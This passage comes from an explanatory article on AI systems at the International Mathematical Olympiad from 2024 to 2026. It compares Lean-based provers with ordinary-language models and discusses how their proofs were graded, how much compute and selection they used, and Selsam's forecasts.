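Meiburg (2025), in *Harmonic*, shared the proofs on the Lean forum on the day of the announcement, and members began going through them. Myers noticed that the statements given to Aristotle included the answers, and asked whether it had worked in easy mode. Harmonic's chief executive, Tudor Achim, replied that a separate system had proposed the answers and had given the prover nothing else. AlphaProof divided the work in the same way. Achim would not explain how the answering system worked.

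Two of the five solutions, the proofs of Problems 3 and 4, have a more serious problem. They use `native_decide`, the tactic that relies on an extra axiom. Kim Morrison, a forum member who reviewed these steps by hand, thought they were correct. But two of the steps triggered runtime errors by looking up list entries that did not exist, then carried on with default values. Morrison wrote, "True, but ... not reassuring."

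Myers considered a proof that needs this kind of review an informal solution, not a formally verified one. By that standard, Aristotle had at most three verified solutions, or 21 points. Achim said that Harmonic could switch the tactic off with little loss of performance, and another member, Niels Voss, was willing to accept the proofs if a trivial substitution removed the axiom. The 2019 rules do not mention axioms, so five solutions could stand under their wording. But people argued about whether these proofs were valid, and the point of using Lean was to make such arguments unnecessary.

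Selsam had also worried that proofs might be too low-level to understand. Aristotle's proof of Problem 1 ran to about 96,000 characters. One forum member noted that the longest proof in a collection of earlier Lean solutions to IMO problems had 47,000. But Myers found Harmonic's long proofs much more readable than AlphaProof's short ones.

ByteDance and Harmonic each wrote their own Lean statements of the problems, although Myers had posted his versions on 16 July 2025. The wording of a statement can affect how hard it is to prove. Problem 1 is about lines in the plane, and Furman wondered whether a version that used only natural numbers would be easier to prove than one about points with real coordinates. The mathlib contributor Bhavik Mehta also found that the theorems in Harmonic's solution files did not match those in its separate statement files.

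Achim explained that there had been no official AI competition and therefore no official Lean statements. The organizers were apparently willing to supply them. Myers says that the IMO's chief coordinator asked him about Lean versions at the start of the event, and that a few days later it became clear that all the AI teams wanted the problems only in English. Simon Willison, on his weblog, quotes OpenAI's Noam Brown as saying that the IMO had invited the company to a formal version about two months earlier, and that the company declined because it was working on reasoning in ordinary language.

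### AxiomProver and the 2026 contest

AxiomProver, a system from the startup Axiom Math, reportedly got a perfect score at the 2026 IMO, solving all six problems when five full solutions were enough for gold. Whether it followed the challenge's other rules is unknown, because there is no confirmed account of how long it took, who wrote the Lean statements, or whether anyone outside the company could run the system beforehand.

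According to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026), researchers normally give AxiomProver a problem in ordinary language, and it writes the Lean statement itself. If it also did this at the IMO, it did a task that the 2019 rules leave to people, but someone independent would then have to check that all six Lean statements match the original problems.

AxiomProver's speed is better documented for the December 2025 Putnam, a university mathematics contest. According to Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026), a proctor passed on each half of the exam only after that half had begun. AxiomProver solved eight of the 12 problems in Lean by the end of the exam day, and the other four in the following days. Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* gives the time for each proof. Problem A2 took 185 minutes, slightly over the three hours students have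 for that half, but the company does not mark it as late.

Axiom has published its Putnam proofs and lets anyone use its online proof-checking service for free, but neither makes the prover itself reproducible. In January 2026, Junqi Liu announced an open-source alternative in *Numina-Lean-Agent solves 12 problems on Putnam2025* and listed AxiomProver, Aristotle and a newer version of Seed-Prover as proprietary.

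The openness rule has become hard to apply. Anyone can download Liu's own system, Numina-Lean-Agent, but it calls Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.2, which are closed models. It also solved the Putnam problems weeks after the exam, and Myers questioned how much it had done without human help. Other open provers, such as DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Goedel-Prover-V2, are usually tested in easy mode. Kimina-Prover is an exception, since its developers trained it to fill in both the answer and the proof. No openly released Lean prover appears to have reached gold on a fresh IMO.

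| System and contest | Complete solutions | Time | Who wrote the Lean statements | Who found the answers | Public before the contest | Enough for gold, all-or-nothing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, 2024 | 3 in Lean, 1 in a geometry language | 2–3 days for each Lean proof; 19 seconds for geometry | Experts, for DeepMind | Gemini 1.5 Pro | No | No, 4 of the 5 needed |
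| Seed-Prover, 2025 | 4, later 5, with a separate geometry program | 3 days for the first 4 | ByteDance | Unknown | No | Only after the extra time |
| Aristotle, 2025 | 5, of which 2 use `native_decide` | Unknown | Harmonic | A separate Harmonic system | No | Yes, if `native_decide` is allowed |
| AxiomProver, 2026 | 6 reported | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown; proprietary in January 2026 | Yes, if the report is right |

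### Solving a problem in words and in Lean

By 2026 the Lean requirement had become a considerable handicap. *deepseek wins imo gold on 12 cents* (2026), a test by the coding-tool maker Cline, lists OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 42 out of 42 on that year's IMO for proofs in ordinary language. In June, general-purpose models given a single attempt had solved fewer than 10% of the problems in Lean-IMO-Bench, a benchmark that requires proofs in Lean. A specialized prover of gold-medal standard solved 48%.

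These figures come from different problems and probably different models, so they do not measure the gap exactly. But a system that organized the work of general-purpose models in Lean raised their score on the same benchmark to 70%, so the models had probably lacked skill in working with Lean more than mathematical ability. The founders' choice of Lean, which was meant to simplify marking, also made the problems harder to answer.

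Lean is more useful where no marking scheme exists. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that an AI agent writing Lean proofs resolved 9 of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, at a few hundred dollars per problem. The agent also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences. A much simpler agent, which alternated between a language model and Lean's checker, solved the same nine Erdős problems, though at greater cost on the hardest ones. These figures include the failures, and Myers had asked Harmonic to commit to reporting its own failures if it ever solved an open problem. Another forum member objected that this was like asking a mathematician after a talk about all the questions they had failed to solve. Myers answered that for a company aiming at mathematical superintelligence,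 the failure rate was part of the result.

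## Judging the ordinary-language results, and Selsam's change of mind

The gold-medal scores that made headlines in July 2025 came from language models that read the problems and wrote their proofs in English. The 2019 rules have no category for such an entry, since Lean's kernel cannot check an English proof. But in 2021, Selsam said he expected the committee to accept one.

### What Selsam said before 2025

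Students at the IMO work informal-to-informal (I2I): they read the problem and write the proof in ordinary language. In Lacker's thread, Rute explained that the challenge had ignored this format because Selsam thought it was so hard. Rute recalled that Selsam had said he would resign if AI ever managed it, in a section of a blog post called "ML-topia."

That view was about what was likely, but Selsam was much more generous about what should count. In May 2021, in Rute's thread, he wrote that an I2I win "without indirecting through F2F" would be "absolutely amazing", and he bet that the committee would agree that the challenge had been won. By "indirecting" he presumably meant translating the problem into Lean, proving it there and translating the proof back. But the committee was inactive and never made a rule that such a win would count.

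By January 2023 Rute was 80% sure that the first winning system would be formal, down from 99%. He wrote in Lacker's thread that the challenge was based on the assumption that a computer would need to give a formal proof to do well and be trusted. Minerva, a Google language model trained on mathematics, had made him doubt this. Commelin drew the opposite conclusion from ChatGPT, which was so good at making false claims sound convincing that he would believe a computer's proof only if a proof assistant had checked it.

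Selsam then posted that formal was "now the underdog", adding, "and I did resign! I just got a new job". When Commelin asked what had changed his mind, he said that there had been no recent breakthrough and that this was the whole point. The models of 2023 were the same as those of a few years before, which could not produce coherent sentences, only bigger. His argument had three steps:

- Scaling a model up reliably lowers its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text.
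- Lower perplexity reliably makes the model more capable.
- There was still plenty of room to add computing power and data, and easy improvements to the algorithms were everywhere.

He agreed that current models were nowhere near IMO standard, but thought this "annoying extrapolation argument" was very strong. He said formal methods needed a lot of hard work from people with little incentive to do it. His own 2020 plan had depended on such work, with volunteers formalizing old problems and programmers writing strategies by hand. He expected informal methods to improve anyway, and the IMO to "eventually fall as a side-effect". Another member asked for his median estimate of the year this would happen, but he did not give one.

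Mario Carneiro objected to the cost. He said that only large companies could run the biggest models, and that if the models kept growing they would become "national level artifacts", whose owners would not spend time on a researcher's mathematics problem. He added that showing something was possible would not be enough to keep it funded. Siddhartha Gadgil, another member, replied that large models might become like power plants, which few companies run and almost everyone uses. Gadgil was closer on the price, as by 2026 Cline's test put the cost of an IMO gold with a DeepSeek model at 12 cents. Carneiro was right that a few companies would build the strongest models.

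At the time, the sceptics had the better evidence. In July 2023 a coordinator gave that year's Problem 1 to ChatGPT, and Myers reported that it produced "a load of nonsense" and did not even guess the answer.

### The AIMO Prize

That November the trading firm XTX Markets set up a $10 million fund, the AIMO Prize, for AI that could win IMO gold in ordinary language. Entrants had to use the problems in the form given to students, write solutions that an expert panel could mark by the usual Olympiad standards, and share their models publicly. Renshaw (2023), in *AI Math Olympiad Prize*, told the Lean forum about the prize and mentioned endorsements from de Moura and Buzzard, both members of Selsam's committee.

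Buzzard went further in the same thread, calling the natural-language approach "a better idea" because it made the question much easier to define. Two of the three problems on the first day of the 2023 contest were "determine" problems, which he had never worked out how to formalize. His comment is close to the best available evidence on whether Selsam would have won his bet, although Buzzard was discussing a different prize.

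Rute worried that a company might win gold with proprietary components, making it ineligible for the prize, and that other teams would then rush to reproduce the result in public. Renshaw thought this sounded like a good outcome. Something similar has since happened. Unreleased models won the two golds of 2025, and a year later official graders gave a gold-level score to the system in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*. It is unclear whether anyone has won the main prize.

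### The golds of July 2025

OpenAI announced its result on 19 July 2025. According to Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025), a team of three, Alex Wei, Sheryl Hsu and Noam Brown, had given the problems to an experimental general-purpose reasoning model. The model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without the internet or other tools. It solved the first five problems and offered no solution to the sixth, scoring 35, the minimum for gold. Of the 630 students, 26 did better.

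Google DeepMind announced the same score two days later. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) describes a version of Gemini that explores several possible solutions in parallel and combines them before answering. The model also worked entirely in ordinary language and within the time limit. It solved the same five problems as OpenAI's model and failed on the sixth. Willison notes that only six students solved that problem completely.

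The two results differ mainly in who marked the proofs. IMO coordinators marked Gemini's by the same criteria as the students'. The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed the score and said the graders had found most of the solutions easy to follow. OpenAI recruited three former IMO medallists as judges. It had turned down the invitation to a Lean version, and Brown said nobody had offered the company an ordinary-language one.

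Official marking involves more than a friendly expert's approval. *IMO 2024 and 2025* (vEnhance, 2025) explains that each problem has a marking scheme, written before the exam, that sets out what typical kinds of progress are worth. (vEnhance is the online name of Evan Chen, who coaches the US team and was a coordinator in both years.) A clean proof along expected lines is quick to mark. According to a comment in *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, if a proof is messy, the coordinators have to work out whether it is valid and agree on how many points to deduct for any gap.

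OpenAI's proofs were messy and written in half-sentences. Alex Meiburg of Harmonic had seen people say they would take points off a student who wrote that way, but he preferred it to language models' usual practice of writing "by a standard result" to cover a step that does not work.

Myers's minimum standard for I2I entries, set in 2023, was that someone who had coordinated the problem at the IMO should independently assess the solution. Gemini's result meets this standard and OpenAI's does not, but the difference is small in practice because OpenAI published its proofs at once and anyone could look for mistakes. Epoch AI, which was otherwise unimpressed, credited both systems with five proofs "without a single logical gap".

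Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement*, reports that the organizers had asked AI companies to wait until 28 July to announce their results. Brown said that a board member had asked OpenAI only to wait until after the award ceremony, which it did. The announcement was received coolly on the forum that had grown up around the challenge. In the thread that Asher (2025) started there, *OpenAI IMO Gold Medal*, Buzzard complained that the discussion had nothing to do with Lean and that OpenAI's haste to announce while everyone else was waiting was "quite distasteful". Neither complaint concerns whether the proofs were right, and he did not say in that thread whether the committee should accept them.

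Selsam was by then at OpenAI. *Inside OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Pre-Training* (2025) names him among the technical staff in a company video that April about pre-training, the phase in which a model learns to predict text. Jiang (2025) posted the news on the challenge's forum in *openai claiming gold medal results*, but Selsam did not join the discussion, and he does not seem to have commented publicly on the result.

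### Computing power and selection

Neither company disclosed how much computing power it had used. One forum member pointed out that nine hours of work means little if the computers draw as much electricity as a city. Terence Tao, the mathematician and former IMO gold medallist, declined to comment on any self-reported result whose method had not been public before the contest. Dolinar also said that the IMO could not validate the companies' methods, including how much computing power they used, so even Google's official certificate covers only the proofs, not how the system produced them.

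These are good reasons not to rank the models against students, but they matter less for the challenge, which always allowed unlimited computing power. Tao's condition is harder to dismiss, since Myers had proposed much the same condition to stop companies from announcing only their good results.

Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* also objects that models often write many solutions and submit only the best, which is like letting several students work separately and hand in only their best attempt. That would be unfair in a contest between people, but choosing the best solution is itself difficult in ordinary language. AlphaProof could make thousands of attempts because Lean could check which one worked. A language model has no such checker, so it has to recognize a correct proof by itself, and each of these systems had only one submission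 per problem.

Selecting the best of many solutions also did not get the models then on sale to a gold-medal score. MathArena, a project that tests models on new contests, had Gemini 2.5 Pro write 32 solutions to each problem and judge them in a knockout tournament. Over four such runs, Gemini solved Problem 3 and earned substantial partial credit on Problems 4 and 5. The Decoder (2025) reports that none of the public models tested, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached the bronze threshold.

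### Were the problems too easy?

Epoch AI bases its case on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, whose scale treats 5 as very easy for an IMO problem and 50 as "brutal". He rated the six problems of 2025 at 5, 20, 25, 15, 15 and 50. Only one other contest since 2000 had five problems rated 25 or lower. Google had already reported in May that Deep Think solved a problem rated 30 from the US national olympiad, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 in 2024. The 2025 contest had no problems rated between 25 and 50, so it didn't test whether the new systems could match those results.

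The proofs also gave no sign of a new kind of ability. Problem 1 concerns n lines that together pass through every point (a, b) with positive whole-number coordinates and a + b at most n + 1. These points form a triangle with n points along each side. A line is "sunny" if it is not parallel to any side, and the task is to find how many of the lines can be sunny.

The main step is to show that when n is at least 4, one of the lines must run along a side of the triangle. The triangle has 3n − 3 points on its boundary, and a line that does not run along a side meets at most two of them. If no line ran along a side, the n lines would cover at most 2n boundary points, which is too few when n is more than 3. A line along a side is not sunny, so removing it leaves the same problem with n − 1 lines and the same number of sunny ones. Repeating this step reduces the problem to n = 3.

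A person can see from a picture that removing a side leaves a smaller triangle of the same shape. Both companies' models instead proved the reduction with paragraphs of algebra. Epoch AI attributes this to a lack of spatial intuition, which the models could make up for with longer reasoning. Problem 3, the hardest of the five, could be solved by the obvious approach of substituting particular numbers, especially primes, into the given condition.

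So the 2025 golds are weak evidence of the limits of the models' ability. They are better evidence of reliability, which Epoch AI credits them with. The easy paper made reliability matter more because it raised the gold threshold to 35, so a system that could not solve Problem 6 would have missed gold by losing a single point on any other problem.

### How surprising it was

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two well-known writers on AI risk, had used IMO gold to test their disagreement about how abruptly AI would improve. According to a discussion under *AI achieves silver medal standard*, Christiano, who expected smoother progress, gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave more than 16%. They staked one "bit" of epistemic credit on the outcome. A bit corresponds to a factor of two, roughly the ratio between their forecasts. Yudkowsky won, but the result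 is weak evidence for his wider views because he had also thought gold unlikely. Prediction markets had at one point put the chance at about 18%.

Wei was no more confident. He said in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* that when Brown asked him about IMO gold in his first week at OpenAI, he thought a gold in 2025 was really unlikely.

### Perfect scores in 2026

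A year later, in July 2026, two Chinese companies reported perfect scores of 42 out of 42, Xiaohongshu with its model dots-note-3.0 and Huawei with a system called Celia. Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, credits Xiaohongshu, known in English as RedNote, with the first perfect score by an AI model. Only seven of the 666 students scored 42.

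The marking of Xiaohongshu's solutions is better documented than that of Huawei's. Xiaohongshu told AFP that it received the problems only after the students had sat the exam, had to answer within a set time and without human help, and submitted its solutions to the IMO's organizers for grading. It described the score as the first perfect one for a language model under the IMO's official judging process. This account comes from the company, not the IMO, but official graders did mark solutions from at least one other AI system that year, the one in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*. It is less clear who marked Huawei's solutions.

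Other perfect scores came from outsiders who ran the models themselves. Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, gave the problems to four systems, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot AI and Axiom Math, and reported a score of 42 for each. Cline reported the same score for GPT-5.6 Sol. These tests lack the authority of an IMO coordinator, but they are useful for showing what a model could do without its developer preparing it for the contest.

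The 2026 results also resolve most of Epoch AI's complaint. The models left no problem unsolved, so the exam did not show the limit of what they could do. The exam was not easy, since the gold threshold fell from 35 points to 29.

### Scaling or a special effort?

Selsam had predicted that informal methods would succeed at the IMO as a side effect of scaling. He was right that informal methods would succeed, but the 2025 evidence is mixed on whether their success was a side effect of scaling, and more mixed for Google than for OpenAI.

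Luong and Lockhart say that Google's team prepared this version of Gemini for the contest by training it further on theorem-proving data, giving it a curated collection of good solutions, and adding general hints on IMO problems to its instructions. OpenAI's Jerry Tworek said that his company's model had received "very little IMO-specific work", and Wei's announcement, quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, emphasized general-purpose methods. But Wei also described the project to Scientific American as a "mad dash" for the IMO over a few months, and Brown said that the company had collected and trained on high-quality mathematical data. One of the Sequoia interviewers remembered that OpenAI's slides already showed IMO gold as a goal when the company pitched to the firm in 2021.

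Andy Jiang, who had brought the news to the challenge's forum, pointed out that a general method can still produce a specialized model. DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero by general methods, for example, but the result could play only Go. Jiang wanted a paper on OpenAI's methods before believing that its model was not specialized.

Selsam's account of what would drive progress was also incomplete. He had argued from falling perplexity, meaning that models were getting better at predicting text. Wei and Hsu gave much of the credit to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, and to letting the model think for hours instead of minutes. Hsu said the extra thinking time brought surprising gains. Both could count as the "algorithmic fruit" in Selsam's third step, but they were not the focus of his argument.

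By 2026, the evidence fits much better with IMO gold being a side effect of general progress. In Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, the mathematician Daniel Litt says that basically every frontier model has had gold on the last IMO. It seems unlikely that each company made a separate rushed effort to get there. Most likely, a short, deliberate push got two companies to gold in 2025, perhaps a year before ordinary progress would have.

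The Lean systems were not far behind the language models, and in 2024 AlphaProof was ahead of them. In 2025 Aristotle solved the same five problems as the language models, if one accepts its use of `native_decide`. AxiomProver's reported perfect score came in the same month as Xiaohongshu's.

Selsam had called the formal approach the underdog because people would not do the work it needed. People mostly didn't, but language models did much of it, from translating AlphaProof's practice problems to planning Aristotle's proofs. Rute observed in Asher's thread that the developers of several recent Lean provers had applied general language-model methods almost directly. The scaling that Selsam expected to favour informal proofs had improved formal ones too.
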